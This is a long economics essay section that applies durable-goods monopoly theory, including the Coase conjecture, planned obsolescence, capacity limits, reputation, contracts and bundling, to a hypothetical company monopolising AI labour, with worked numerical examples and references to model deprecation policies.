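A monopolist that expects a rival may prefer to sell even if it could rent to anonymous customers. Bucovetsky and Chilton (1986), in *Concurrent Renting and Selling in a Durable-Goods Monopoly under Threat of Entry*, found that the monopolist does best by both renting and selling before the rival arrives. Selling reduces the number of customers who could switch to the rival, because those who already own the good don't need the rival's version.

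Suppose, for example, that a rival with an equally good product enters Bulow's market in the second period, and each firm then decides how much to supply. If the first firm has only rented, each firm supplies a third of the market at a price of 1/3, and the first firm earns about 0.361 over the two periods. If it has only sold, it earns about 0.364. It earns the most, 0.375, by serving half the market in the first period, selling to half of those customers and renting to the others. Bucovetsky and Chilton found that the best mixture earns the firm as much as if it could choose its second-period supply first and make the rival adapt to it.

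An AI monopolist worried about a rival might therefore sell copies of its weights to some customers, or persuade them to pay in advance for several years of access. Either would take those customers out of the market for a while. The firm would then also have a reason to offer lower prices to everyone else, which is how Coase's problem begins.

Customers may also want to own the AI because they fear losing access. *Screening by mode of trade* (Beccuti and Möller, 2021) gives the example of the 2019 American trade embargo, which stopped Google from licensing its apps for Huawei's phones. In the paper's model, the firm recognises its customers, and trade may be impossible in the second period. If the firm has to choose between renting and selling, it rents when future trade is likely and sells when future trade is unlikely. If it can do both and is more patient than its customers, it may do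 best by selling to high-value customers and renting to low-value ones.

With very few customers, selling can be better for the firm than renting, even without a rival or any risk to access. *Durable Good Monopoly* considers a market with one high-value and one low-value customer. If their values are 100 and 20 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, renting at 100 earns 190 over two periods. A seller that follows the Pacman strategy charges the first customer 190 and the second 20 a period later, for a discounted total of 208. A monopolist over AI labour would have far more customers, though the market for a product such as a complete copy of its weights might consist of a few governments and very large companies.

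### What sellers of data do

No study has tested these theories on a monopolist over AI labour, because no such monopolist has ever existed. The closest comparison may be the market for business data, such as lists of companies and their contacts, which also cost a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy. *Data Sales and Data Dilution* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2023) models a monopolist that sells data to firms, which use it to lower their costs. The data is worth less to a firm if its competitors also have it, so each buyer worries about how many more copies the monopolist will sell.

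At their interest rate of 4.2 per cent a year, and with one round of sales a year, their formulas imply that a seller who can't commit earns about a third of what it would if it could, for data of a given quality. Subscriptions restore the full profit if old data becomes worthless each period, because customers then have to keep paying. If old data stays useful for longer, they restore only part of that profit.

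Liu and colleagues then collected information on 3,683 products from Datarade, a large online marketplace for data. They looked at which ways of paying each seller offered, and many products came with more than one. The table gives the share of products offering each one and how that share varied, in percentage points, with the characteristics of the seller or the data:

| | One-off purchase | Monthly licence | Yearly licence | Payment by usage |
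|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of products offering it | 46% | 28% | 38% | 37% |
| Seller has had two rounds of venture funding, not one | −5.2 | +6.4 | +7.5 | No clear difference |
| Potential market is 10 per cent larger | No clear difference | +1.4 | +1.7 | No clear difference |
| Data goes out of date faster, by one-tenth of the ranking | +2.7 | −1.2 | −1.1 | +2.3 |

The figures for licences fit the model. It predicts that sellers short of cash will prefer a single payment now, that subscriptions are more attractive in a larger market, and that sellers gain less from subscriptions when data ages quickly. But the figures show only correlations, and the study did not measure the profit from each payment method.

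Payment by usage, the closest equivalent to charging per token, follows a different pattern from licences. It has no clear link with market size and, like one-off purchase, is more common for data that ages quickly. Sellers that had raised more money in total were somewhat more likely to offer it, but the number of funding rounds made no clear difference. The study therefore supports a link between market power and subscriptions more strongly than one between market power and payment by usage.

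A high price can also have benefits. In the model, a seller that expects to earn more from its data invests more in the data's quality. Better data lowers costs for the firms that use it, and they pass some of the saving on to their own customers through lower prices. Liu and colleagues find that these customers are better off under subscriptions unless they can very easily substitute one product for another. The firms that buy the data don't share in this gain, because the monopolist charges them everything the data is worth to them. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Liu and colleagues had not found a satisfactory estimate of how easily consumers substitute between products, so they calculated results for a range of values.

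## Planned obsolescence and limited capacity

A monopolist that sells copies outright can still limit later supply. It can make the copies wear out, so that customers have to buy again, or keep its capacity too small to flood the market. Both give buyers less reason to wait for a price cut.

### Goods that wear out too soon

In *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986), Bulow found that a monopolist seller would normally make its goods wear out too soon. Many people suspect manufacturers of doing this so that customers have to buy again. The standard objection is that customers notice and pay less for a machine that lasts five years than for one that lasts ten, so a firm should earn most by making goods last as long as is worth the cost. Bulow reached his result while assuming that customers do notice.

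A firm that sells its goods, unlike one that rents them out, supplies more in the second period than is good for its profit. Wear reduces that supply because the firm usually replaces only some of the units that wear out. Buyers foresee the smaller supply, so they pay more for the service they get.

In Bulow's example there are two periods and no discounting. When q units are in use, one more customer would pay 100 − q dollars for a period's use. A unit costs $20 to make in the first period, whether or not it lasts into the second, and $10 to make in the second. Durability is free, so letting a unit wear out is pure waste. Yet the seller does best by making 40 units, letting half of them fail, and then making 35 more. The middle row of the table applies Bulow's demand and costs to a seller that makes every unit last:

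| | Firm's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting, every unit lasts | $4,050 | $2,025 | $6,075 |
| Selling, every unit lasts | $3,645 | $2,632.50 | $6,277.50 |
| Selling, half the units fail | $3,725 | $2,312.50 | $6,037.50 |

Planned obsolescence costs customers $320 and raises the seller's profit by $80, only a fifth of the $405 that the seller loses by selling instead of renting. A monopolist that expects a rival has a reason both to sell instead of renting and to make its goods last longer.

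Software lets a firm shorten a product's life after selling it. *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence* (Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev, 2025) models a monopolist that can do this. In the model, the monopolist does shorten the product's life, but it would earn more if it could commit to a lifespan at the start. An AI company that sold permanent licences but could switch off copies remotely would have the same problem, because customers would pay less for a copy that might stop working.

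### Replacement sales

Wear also gives the firm future income to protect. In Coase's land market, the owner has nothing left to earn once everyone has bought. If the good wears out, customers need replacements every year, and the firm makes money on those only if the price stays above cost. *Durable Good Monopolies with Rational Expectations and Replacement Sales* (Bond and Samuelson, 1984) found that when some time passes between rounds of sales, the firm therefore keeps the quantity below the competitive level for good.

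In *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*, Karp (1995) studied a firm that can change its price continuously. The competitive outcome is still an equilibrium, but so are many others with higher prices. In the higher-priced equilibria, buyers expect the price to fall as the number of units in use grows. Each extra sale earns the firm a margin but reduces its future profit by the same amount, so it gains nothing by selling faster.

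If demand is linear and a share d of the units wears out each year, the smallest stable quantity Karp finds is (r + d)/(r + 2d) of the competitive quantity, where r is the interest rate. At 10 per cent interest, this is 92 per cent of the competitive quantity if 1 per cent of units wear out each year, 67 per cent if 10 per cent do, and 55 per cent if half do. A monopolist with full commitment would supply half the competitive quantity.

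Deneckere and Liang (2008), in *Imperfect durability and the Coase conjecture*, study goods that fail at random. When failures are rare, Coase's outcome is the only stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which behaviour does not depend on past prices. When failures are frequent, the firm keeps all its monopoly power. In between, both outcomes are possible, as is a third with even less output than under ordinary monopoly. In Karp's model, the firm can keep some monopoly power at any rate of wear, but very little when wear is slow, so for practical purposes the two papers mostly agree.

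### New models and retired ones

An AI model's weights do not wear out, so a copy loses value mainly when a better model appears. New versions bring owners back to the market, as wear does for physical goods, but the owners still have the old version. If a company owns a copy that does $100,000 worth of work a year, and a new model would do $150,000 worth, the company will pay at most $50,000 a year for the new model. A customer that had only rented the old model, and could no longer get it, might pay up to $150,000 a year.

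In *Product Durability and Innovations*, Fishman and Rob (1997) point out that an owner pays only for the benefit an improvement brings before the next model arrives, even though later models build on it. Under their assumptions, with 10 per cent interest and one new model a year, the seller collects just under a tenth of each improvement's lasting value. They report that a monopolist that sells its product therefore innovates too slowly, and that renting or planned obsolescence would restore the efficient pace. When two firms compete to innovate first, renting makes innovation too fast.

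Frequent upgrades can even weaken a seller. *Quality Upgrades and (the Loss) of Market Power* (Anton and Biglaiser, 2007) studies a monopolist whose product improves every period, with each upgrade useful only to customers who have all the earlier ones. The customers are all alike, and the firm can charge them everything the upgrades are worth by renting the product. If it sells instead, there are also equilibria in which it collects only one period's value of each upgrade, which is a tenth of the lasting value when δ is 0.9. Customers can refuse a higher price because they expect a better deal on a larger upgrade later.

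Selling a deliberately weakened version alongside the full one does not reliably solve the problem either. *Damaged durable goods, upgrades, and the Coase conjecture* (2018) finds that this works as a commitment only if people who buy one version cannot later buy the other. If they can upgrade, the Coase conjecture still holds.

AI companies also switch off old models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's own service on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its technical name. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises six months' notice for most models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action.

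New models arrive much faster than old ones are retired. Anthropic released versions of its Fable model in June, September and November 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the September release lowered costs for some users. Under Anthropic's schedule, the June version will stay available until at least June 2027. Customers can therefore keep using an older model for a while if the new one is not worth its price.

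The companies give practical reasons for retiring models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number it serves. *Deprecation notice*, an email from OpenAI reposted on its developer forum, cites reliability and a simpler choice of models. These explanations are plausible, because a company that rents out its models has sold few copies that it could make obsolete. If an old model took too many customers from a new one, the company could raise the old one's price.

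Retirement could still help a monopolist by removing a cheap alternative that some customers value. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after some paying users complained, and withdrew it again in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). But retirement is a weak commitment, because a monopolist that kept an old model's weights could bring it back as a cheap option whenever it wanted more customers. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and hopes to offer past models again.

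When a model is retired, customers also lose part of what they invested in using AI. Anthropic advises them to test a replacement thoroughly before they switch, and some will have to adjust their software. But a company that has reorganised its staff around AI does not have to do that again, so most of the investment in adopting AI outlasts any one model.

### When selling faster costs more

Coase's result holds only if the firm can serve almost the whole market at once. In Kahn's model, selling faster raises the cost of each extra unit, so buyers know that the price can fall only gradually, and the firm makes a profit. It still sells more at every moment than a firm that could commit to its plans. But McAfee and Wiseman point out that this profit disappears as the extra cost of selling faster shrinks towards zero.

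A firm can also limit its speed by building a small factory. Bulow gives an example with the same demand as before, in which each unit of capacity costs $20 and lets the firm make one unit per period at no further cost. A firm that rents builds capacity for 40 units, makes 40 in the first period and 10 in the second, and earns $4,100. A firm that sells builds capacity for only 28 units and uses all of it in both periods. The seller's inability to commit leaves both sides worse off than under renting, as the firm earns $3,920 and its customers gain $1,960 instead of $2,050.

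Boyce, Church and Vojtassak (2012) also find, in a two-period model, that a capacity limit can raise the firm's profit. When people are patient, the limit stops the firm from increasing its output in the second period, as it otherwise would. But a capacity limit reassures buyers only if they believe the firm will not raise it later.

### Why the firm does not build more

McAfee and Wiseman use a model to explain why buyers might believe this. In the first case, the firm chooses its capacity once and can never add to it. It sells at a constant rate until everyone has bought. Each buyer could wait for a slightly lower price, so today's price is an average of the values of the buyers still to come, weighted towards those who will buy sooner. If sales are slow, the low-value buyers won't buy for years and hardly affect today's price.

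McAfee and Wiseman calculate that the most profitable capacity earns about 56 per cent of the static monopoly profit when buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At 10 per cent interest, their solution implies that the firm serves 3.7 per cent of the market a year and takes about 27 years to reach everyone. The opening price is about 0.65, compared with 0.5 under static monopoly and 0.016 with unlimited capacity and daily price changes. Buyers' total gain is about 0.10, less than the 0.125 under static monopoly, because most of them wait so long.

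The general guarantee of 29.8 per cent comes from looking only at the buyers whom a static monopolist would serve. Each of them values the good at no less than the static monopoly price. If the firm takes T years to serve them all, and x is the interest rate multiplied by T, its profit is at least this fraction of the static monopoly profit:

(1 − e^(−x)(1 + x))/x.

The firm's capacity determines x, the interest rate multiplied by the time it takes to sell what a static monopolist would sell immediately. The firm is guaranteed the largest fraction of static monopoly profit, 0.298, when x is about 1.79. At 10 per cent interest, selling that quantity then takes about 18 years. Profit comes close to this minimum when nearly all buyers value the good almost equally, because a static monopolist would serve nearly everyone immediately and the delay costs the firm much of that profit.

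Now suppose the firm can add capacity at any time. We can work backwards from the end:

1. When only a few buyers are left, the firm would use extra capacity for at most one round of sales. If rounds are very short, that round brings in almost nothing, while the capacity costs as much as ever. The firm does not build.
2. One round earlier, everyone knows that the firm will not build later, so its present capacity is effectively final. The best capacity for a small remaining market is lower than for a large one. The firm therefore already has at least as much as it wants, and again does not build.
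3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the firm can choose a small capacity at the start and buyers will believe that it will not grow.

In Coase's market, buyers' backward reasoning hurts the firm because they know the price will fall to its lowest level almost immediately. When capacity is limited, buyers foresee the same final price, but it may be decades away. To reach it quickly, the firm would need an enormous factory that it would use only briefly. *Production Capacity for Durable Goods* (2001) similarly concludes that a monopolist competing with its own future sales supplies a market more slowly than any other seller.

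However small the cost of capacity, the firm keeps at least 29.8 per cent of its static monopoly profit, provided that rounds are short enough and the lowest-value buyer values the good only slightly above marginal cost. If capacity were free, its profit would fall almost to zero. Rounds must be short because a firm that changes its price once a month might recover a small building cost within that month. The firm must also pay for capacity upfront. If it could hire a factory by the hour, the hire would be an ordinary marginal cost of that hour's extra sales. The result also assumes that the firm starts with no capacity and that no new buyers arrive.

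### Computing power as capacity

Data centres are expensive and slow to build, but selling a copy of a model's weights takes almost no computing power. If customers had their own computers, a monopolist could supply all of them within days, limited perhaps by the number of engineers available to help with installation. Limited capacity therefore protects the firm least when it sells permanent copies, which is also where Coase's argument is strongest.

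When a firm sells inference, its computing power limits total use as well as the speed of sales, because a computer stays busy for as long as a customer is using it. McAfee and Wiseman's factory, by contrast, can move on to the next buyer after each sale. If the most that customers would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the firm has enough computers for 30 per cent of the market, a price below 0.7 would attract more customers than it could serve. Customers can therefore expect a much lower price only if they also expect new data centres or more efficient models.

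Ageing computers tighten this limit. Bond and Samuelson found that a firm whose product wears out may choose a capacity so small that it can never reach the competitive quantity. Likewise, if a firm adds a million computers a year to its data centres and each lasts five years, it will never have more than five million, though newer ones may do more work.

A monopolist might create a shortage on purpose or be unable to avoid one, and the two can look alike. Suppose the computing needed to serve one customer costs 0.2 per period. The monopolist's best price is 0.6, so it builds enough for 40 per cent of the market, while competitive firms would build enough for 80 per cent. All its computers are busy, so it can truthfully tell new customers that it has no room, even though it chose not to build more. If a lack of chips or electricity instead limits it to 30 per cent of the market, the price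 rises to 0.7 and its profit falls from 0.16 to 0.15, so it would build more if it could.

Full data centres therefore do not show whether a shortage is deliberate. A shortage is more likely to be deliberate if a firm declines to expand even though chips, sites and electricity are available and customers would pay far more than the cost of new computing. Usage limits are harder to interpret. McAfee and Wiseman note that a seller turning buyers away could raise its price and still sell just as much. A company that limits use without raising its price may be trying to attract customers or keep their goodwill.

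Anthropic's model retirement policy offers some evidence of scarce computing capacity in 2026. The company says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". It has little reason to create a shortage deliberately, because customers it could not serve might go to its strong competitors. The policy does not show how severe the shortage is, or how much a monopolist with the same computers would charge.

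A monopolist might also start with too much capacity. If it formed through a merger, it would inherit the computers that the merged firms had built to compete with each other. It could also add capacity without building anything, by moving computers from training new models to serving customers. A firm that rented at one price to everyone might leave some of these computers idle rather than cut its price. A firm that sold long contracts would be tempted to sell cheaper contracts for the idle computers later, and customers who knew about this spare capacity would have a reason to wait.

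## Commitment through reputation, contracts and bundles

A firm that sells permanent copies of its AI, and could supply everyone tomorrow, can still charge a high price if customers believe it will not cut that price later. In Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that commitment "just isn't that hard", since firms make commitments to workers, customers and contractors all the time. A monopolist that gives in to the temptation to cut doesn't get the extra profit it hoped for, because buyers foresee the cuts. Tabarrok reports that his co-author, Tim Groseclose, considers this argument more of a vibe than a theory. There are several proper theories of commitment, and they rely on quite different features of the market.

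### A reputation worth keeping

Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, proved that as the time between price changes approaches zero, a durable-goods monopolist can earn any profit from zero up to the static monopoly profit in equilibrium. The profitable equilibria depend on customers' expectations. As long as the firm keeps to the expected prices, customers expect it to continue. If it ever charges less, they expect it to behave like Coase's monopolist from then on and refuse to pay more than Coase's price.

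Suppose customers' values run evenly from 0 to 1, supply is free and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If customers expect the firm to open at about 0.496 and then lower its price by only 1 per cent a year, about 45 per cent of them buy immediately and the rest buy very gradually as the price falls. The firm earns about 0.248 from this plan, almost as much as the 0.25 it would earn with full commitment.

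Once the first customers have bought, the firm is tempted to cut its price faster than planned. If the highest remaining value is v, keeping to the plan is worth about 0.076v². A firm that can change its price daily would earn only about 0.008v² after losing its reputation, so it keeps to the plan. But a firm that changes its price once a year would still earn 0.118v² without its reputation, so it would abandon the plan, and customers would not believe it in the first place. Fast price changes cause the firm's problem in Coase's argument, but they also reduce its profit after losing its reputation by enough to keep it to the plan.

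The price has to keep falling, however slowly. If it never fell, the firm would have no future sales to lose, so any cut would bring in extra money.

This is also why the result needs the no-gap case, where the firm always has more customers to sell to and so always has something to lose. If the lowest value were 0.2, the firm would eventually do best to sell to everyone left at 0.2, regardless of its reputation. Because customers would foresee that cut, the high-price equilibria would disappear. AI labour probably has no such gap, so reputation could keep its price high.

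However, the theorem only shows that a high price is possible. The same market also has Coase's low-price equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't show which will occur. The high price also depends on customers agreeing about which price cuts break the plan. An AI company has reason to cut its price whenever computing gets cheaper, and customers may not be able to tell such a cut from a broken promise. They may also not see private discounts.

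A firm might instead hope customers believe it is the type that never cuts its price, but this seems to help less. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* reports a 2005 result by Inderst that Coase's prediction still holds unless customers initially think this fairly likely.

Surprisingly, a potential entrant can also allow a durable-goods monopolist to act as if it could commit to future prices (*One is Almost Enough for Monopoly*, Ausubel and Deneckere, 1987).

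### Refunds if the price falls

A firm can also promise that if it ever cuts its price, it will refund the difference to everyone who paid more. Nava and Schiraldi (2019), in *Differentiated Durable Goods Monopoly*, credit Butz (1990) with showing that such best-price provisions can get round the monopolist's commitment problem.

In the market where a quarter of customers value the good at 100 and the rest at 20, the firm charges 100, guarantees to refund the difference if it later cuts the price, and sells only to the high-value customers. Cutting the price to 20 would then bring in 0.75 × 20 = 15 from new customers, but the firm would owe existing customers 0.25 × 80 = 20. The firm therefore doesn't cut the price, high-value customers gain nothing by waiting, and the firm earns the full 25. Like a landlord, the firm has to give existing customers the benefit of any price cut.

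With these two values, the guarantee prevents the price cut whenever more than a fifth of customers have the high value. Those are exactly the cases in which a firm that could commit to a price would choose 100 over 20, so the guarantee works whenever the firm needs it.

The firm also can't easily pay customers to give up the guarantee, because a customer who gets such an offer can guess that a price cut is coming and will ask for most of the 80.

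The guarantee works only if customers find out about price cuts and the contract clearly defines what counts as the same product. Both conditions are hard to meet when the product is AI. A monopolist could leave the price of its old model alone and release a slightly different one for much less. A guarantee that covered any model of equal ability would prevent this, but the customer and the firm could argue for years about whether two models were equally able.

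### Contracts that the firm has no reason to replace

Hart and Tirole found that long contracts leave the firm no better off than selling without commitment if the two sides can renegotiate them. Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, find that the firm can do better. In their model, each customer places either a high or a low value on the product. A contract can run for many periods, and in each period the firm either keeps the old contract or replaces it with a new one. The firm's profit stays above the low value by some fixed amount, however patient the firm and its customers are.

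The slides that Brzustowski, Georgiadis and Szentes (2021) prepared on this result describe a simple contract that achieves it. Applied to customers with values of 100 and 20 who are very patient, it could work like this:

1. Each customer reports a value to the contract, which works like a sealed computer program and does not show the report to the firm.
2. About 91 per cent of the customers who report 100 get the good immediately, for about 21.3.
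3. From then on, the contract picks remaining customers at random and charges each of them exactly the value they reported. At 10 per cent interest, the average wait is about 14 months.

High-value customers could get the good for 20 by reporting the low value, but they would probably have to wait, so they report honestly. After the first round, only 3 per cent of the remaining customers have the high value. A new contract could earn at most 20 per remaining customer, by selling to everyone at that price. The old contract is also worth 20 per customer, so the firm gains nothing by replacing it.

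The firm earns about 20.3 per potential customer in total, compared with 20 under Coase's prediction and 25 with full commitment. It gains very little in this case, though a more elaborate contract might do better.

The contract also has to hide each customer's report from the firm. If the firm could see which customers had reported 100, it would replace the contract and charge them 100. An AI company that runs its own billing system and can see what each customer uses the AI for would find it hard to convince anyone that it wasn't looking.

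### Very few customers

The Pacman result of Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski requires no contract, only a small number of customers whose values the firm knows. Suppose three governments would pay up to $10 billion, $6 billion and $2 billion for a copy of the AI's weights, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The firm charges $10 billion until the first government buys, then $6 billion, then $2 billion. Its income is worth 10 + 5.4 + 1.62 = $17.02 billion today, out of a possible $18 billion. Opening at $6 billion would attract two governments at once but earn only 12 + 1.8 = $13.8 billion.

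The firm's threat to keep the price at 10 until the first government buys is believable because that government makes up more than half the market. With a million customers, the firm would not delay sales to the rest just because one refused to buy. Even with three governments, the firm would have to know what each was willing to pay, and each would have good reason to hide it.

### Customers who can leave

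Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, found that a monopolist can benefit when its customers have an alternative to buying from it. In their model, customers can abandon the purchase at any time and take this alternative. If it is worth something to all of them, the only equilibrium is for the firm to charge the monopoly price in every period.

Suppose customers with values of 100 and 20 can all get an alternative that is worth 5 to them. The most they will pay for the firm's product is then 95 and 15. The firm charges 95, and low-value customers must decide whether to wait for a price cut. The firm would never charge less than 15, since everyone still in the market would pay that much. Waiting would therefore gain low-value customers at most 5 next period, which is worth 4.5 today. They can get 5 now by taking the alternative, so they leave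 the market. Only high-value customers could still be there next period, so the firm would have no reason to cut its price, and high-value customers may as well buy now.

The firm earns 0.25 × 95 = 23.75, compared with 20.5 without the alternative. The alternative makes the firm's product less attractive but takes away the customers the firm would have been tempted to cut prices for.

Groseclose thinks this explains why e-book prices stay well above cost. A reader who doesn't buy a book today may buy another one, rent the film or go to the library, and never come back to the book. Tabarrok prefers the explanation that publishers can commit to a price. Both agree that their data rule out the Pacman strategy.

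Fanning (2021), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, points out that Board and Pycia's result relies heavily on only the seller making offers, which means the last customer in the market can never hope for more than their alternative is worth. In Fanning's model, published in *Econometrica* in 2026, customers can make counter-offers, and there is a tiny chance that either side is too stubborn to move from its price. The firm can then charge no more than the value of the worst alternative any customer has, or half the lowest value any customer puts on the good, whichever is higher.

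In Fanning's example, buyers' values are spread evenly from 1 to 5. If the alternative is worth 0.5, the firm can charge only 0.5 and earns 0.5, whereas by Board and Pycia's reasoning it would charge 2.25 and earn about 1.27. If the alternative improves to 1.25, the firm's profit in Fanning's model rises to 0.78, so the firm may still welcome some competition.

The price the firm can charge also depends on whether customers differ in how much they value the good or in how much their alternatives are worth. Suppose everyone values the good at 1, and alternatives are worth anything from 0 to 1. Fanning finds that the firm can then charge about 0.5 and earn the full monopoly profit of 0.25. If values run from 0 to 1 instead and nobody has a good alternative, the firm has to sell for almost nothing. An AI monopolist would therefore find it easier to keep its price high if its customers did equally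 valuable work and differed mainly in how cheaply they could get it done without the AI.

Board and Pycia's model better fits small businesses that face a posted price, and Fanning's better fits large companies that negotiate. Neither fits well if customers who choose an alternative can come back later. A company that keeps its accountants for another year, or makes do with a free AI model, can wait more easily and still buy the monopolist's AI when the price falls. It would leave the market for good only by doing something hard to undo, such as signing a ten-year outsourcing contract.

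The timing of the alternative also matters. Fanning describes a 2017 result by Hwang and Li in which the alternative arrives at a random time and both sides see it arrive. In that case, the price falls almost immediately to what the lowest-value customer would accept instead of waiting for the alternative. Customers who expect a rival AI but can't buy it yet are in much the same position.

### A cheap version and an expensive one

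Nava and Schiraldi study a monopolist that sells two versions of its product to customers who each want only one. They show that the firm can always earn a profit by giving one version away, or selling it for almost nothing, and charging for the other. Every customer then has one of the versions, so the firm has no remaining customers to attract by cutting prices.

Suppose each customer's values for the two versions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and supplying them costs the firm nothing. The firm gives one version away and charges 1/3 for the other. Two-ninths of customers prefer the second version enough to pay for it, and the firm earns about 0.074. With full commitment, it would charge about 0.58 for either version and earn about 0.385. Selling two versions lets the firm keep about a fifth of its monopoly profit, whereas a firm with one version and instant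 price changes would earn almost nothing.

On this view, Board and Pycia's alternative is a free version that someone else supplies. Nava and Schiraldi conclude that Coase's essential idea is that the firm quickly serves the whole market. The price ends up near cost only when the firm has just one version to sell.

AI companies that offer a free model and an expensive one seem to fit this theory, except that the theory's customers leave the market once they have chosen. If customers can switch later, the firm will be tempted to offer users of the free version a discount on the better one. Nava and Schiraldi find that this limits how much the firm can charge, unless the better version costs more to supply than anyone would gain by switching to it. An AI user can usually move to a better model in seconds, so a free model does little to help a monopolist keep its prices high unless the better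 one is expensive to run.

Selling different amounts to different customers may work better. In *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture*, Strulovici (2013) studies a firm that negotiates over the quantity or quality of what it sells and can always propose a new contract. Each extra unit is worth less to the customer than the one before. When there is little risk that talks will break down, each customer quickly gets the efficient amount. The firm collects the whole gain from low-value customers and part of the extra gain from high-value ones, because a contract for the small amount that suits a low-value customer is less attractive to a high-value one. AI labour fits this description fairly well, since a large bank would want more of it than a small shop needs.

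### Digital goods that cost nothing to extend

Unlike with most physical goods, a software seller can add features to a copy at no extra cost, and the buyer can ignore any that are not useful. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li 2026, formerly titled *Coasian Dynamics with Set-Valued Allocative Efficiency*) shows that these properties can weaken Coase's argument even in the gap case, where the reputation mechanism described by Ausubel and Deneckere fails.

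In the current version, a data broker sells lists of consumers to a producer. The producer has a private cost of serving each consumer and ignores those who would pay less than that. Low-cost producers can therefore make use of longer lists. The result depends on how the broker makes offers:

- If the broker can offer a menu of lists at different prices, it gets the full commitment profit immediately, however patient the two sides are. Every producer finds something on the menu, so the broker gains nothing by delaying any sale.
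- If the broker can offer only one list at one price in each period, then for patient players there are equilibria with any profit from the lowest producer's value up to nearly the commitment profit.

In the high-profit equilibria, the broker starts with a long list at a high price and gradually moves to shorter, cheaper ones. If the broker departs from this plan, the producer expects it to sell the full list for what the highest-cost producer would pay. This expectation is credible because including the extra names costs the broker nothing.

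The threat would fail with a physical product because everyone would know that the seller would save money by lowering the quality once the keenest buyers had left the market. Li shows that when higher quality costs more to supply, there is essentially one equilibrium outcome.

The range of possible profits can be very narrow. Suppose consumers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and producers' costs from 0 to 1/3. By Li's formulas, the broker earns between 0.222 and 0.231 per consumer, so lack of commitment lowers its profit by at most 4 per cent. The range is narrow because Li assumes that a broker with only one list would want to sell it to every producer anyway, so lack of commitment can reduce only the extra profit from selling different lists to different producers. In Coase's market, the firm wants to leave out half the customers, and Li does not work out what happens to digital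 goods in that case.

A copy of an AI model's weights has both of Li's properties. Handing over a model that can write legal contracts as well as code costs the seller no more than handing over one that can only code, and a customer who needs only a programmer can ignore the extra ability. Li's result applies better to selling complete copies than to selling inference, where a better answer often takes more computing.

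Whether the firm offers one product or a menu then matters a lot. Li cites a survey of more than 210,000 data products in which only about 4,200 had a public price, so most sales probably involve private negotiation. AI companies publish long menus of models with prices, which is closer to the case where the firm gets its full commitment profit. But Li assumes that each sale is final, so the result for menus would not apply directly if customers subscribed and the two sides could renegotiate.

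### Many tasks in one bundle

Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, comes closest to describing general-purpose labour. A seller has K goods, all free to supply, and negotiates with one buyer who may want all of them. Each good is worth either a low or a high amount to the buyer, and these values are independent across goods. In each period, the seller can offer any bundles of the remaining goods at any prices, but it can't commit to future offers.

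Suppose each good is a task worth 100 to the buyer with probability 1/4 and 20 otherwise. The average value is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40. With a single task, as in the market with two kinds of buyer, the seller would earn 25 with commitment and, if the buyer were patient, close to 20 without it. With many tasks, Whitmeyer proves that one of two things can happen:

- If K(1 − δ) grows without limit, revenue per task approaches 40 and the buyer keeps almost nothing.
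- If δ approaches 1 fast enough that (1 − δ)e^(AK) shrinks to zero, where A is a fixed number that depends on the values, revenue per task approaches 20 and the buyer keeps the other 20.

The seller without commitment can therefore do much better than a committed seller of a single task, because a buyer's total value for many tasks is easy to predict. The standard deviation of the value is about 35 for one task, about 3.5 for the average of 100 tasks, and about 0.35 for the average of 10,000. A committed seller of 100 tasks could already earn about 33 per task by selling them only as a bundle. Earlier research established this advantage of bundling for sellers that can commit.

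To see why it survives without commitment, suppose the seller negotiates each task separately and earns about 20 per task. If δ is 0.99, the buyer expects to gain about 20 per task by waiting one period, which is worth 19.8 today. The buyer would therefore pay up to about 40 − 19.8 = 20.2 per task to have everything now. If the seller offers the whole bundle at just under that price, the buyer will almost surely accept. The seller then earns slightly more than 20 per task, so earning 20 can't be an equilibrium. Whitmeyer shows that a similar offer rules out every equilibrium in which the seller earns much less than 40.

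The argument fails when buyers lose almost nothing by waiting. A buyer who values every task at 100 can then pretend to value them all at 20 until the price comes down.

Whitmeyer also gives a minimum revenue for any number of tasks. At 10 per cent interest, it implies that the following numbers are enough to guarantee the seller 25 or 35 per task:

| Price changes | Tasks for at least 25 | Tasks for at least 35 |
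|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Once a month | 17,000 | 185,000 |
| Once a day | 520,000 | 5.6 million |

The formula gives a number of tasks that is enough, but the seller may need far fewer. The table still shows that changing prices more often hurts the seller, as Coase argued. For any fixed number of tasks, revenue per task falls towards 20 as the time between price changes shrinks to zero. It rises towards 40 if that time is fixed and the number of tasks grows. Whitmeyer's theorem does not determine what the seller earns between these extremes.

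### Is general-purpose labour such a bundle?

A copy of a general-purpose model's weights closely resembles Whitmeyer's bundle. One purchase gives a company the skills of a programmer, a translator and a bookkeeper, along with thousands of others, and the seller can't easily remove the ones a customer hasn't paid for. A subscription with unlimited use is also a bundle, though a temporary one.

Charging a fixed price per token does not bundle tasks together. The customer decides separately for each task whether the AI is worth using, and pays nothing for the tasks where it isn't. Whitmeyer finds that if the seller must negotiate each good separately, revenue falls back to 20 per task, even when a bundle would have earned 40. A monopolist would therefore have to give up simple payment by usage to benefit from the breadth of its AI.

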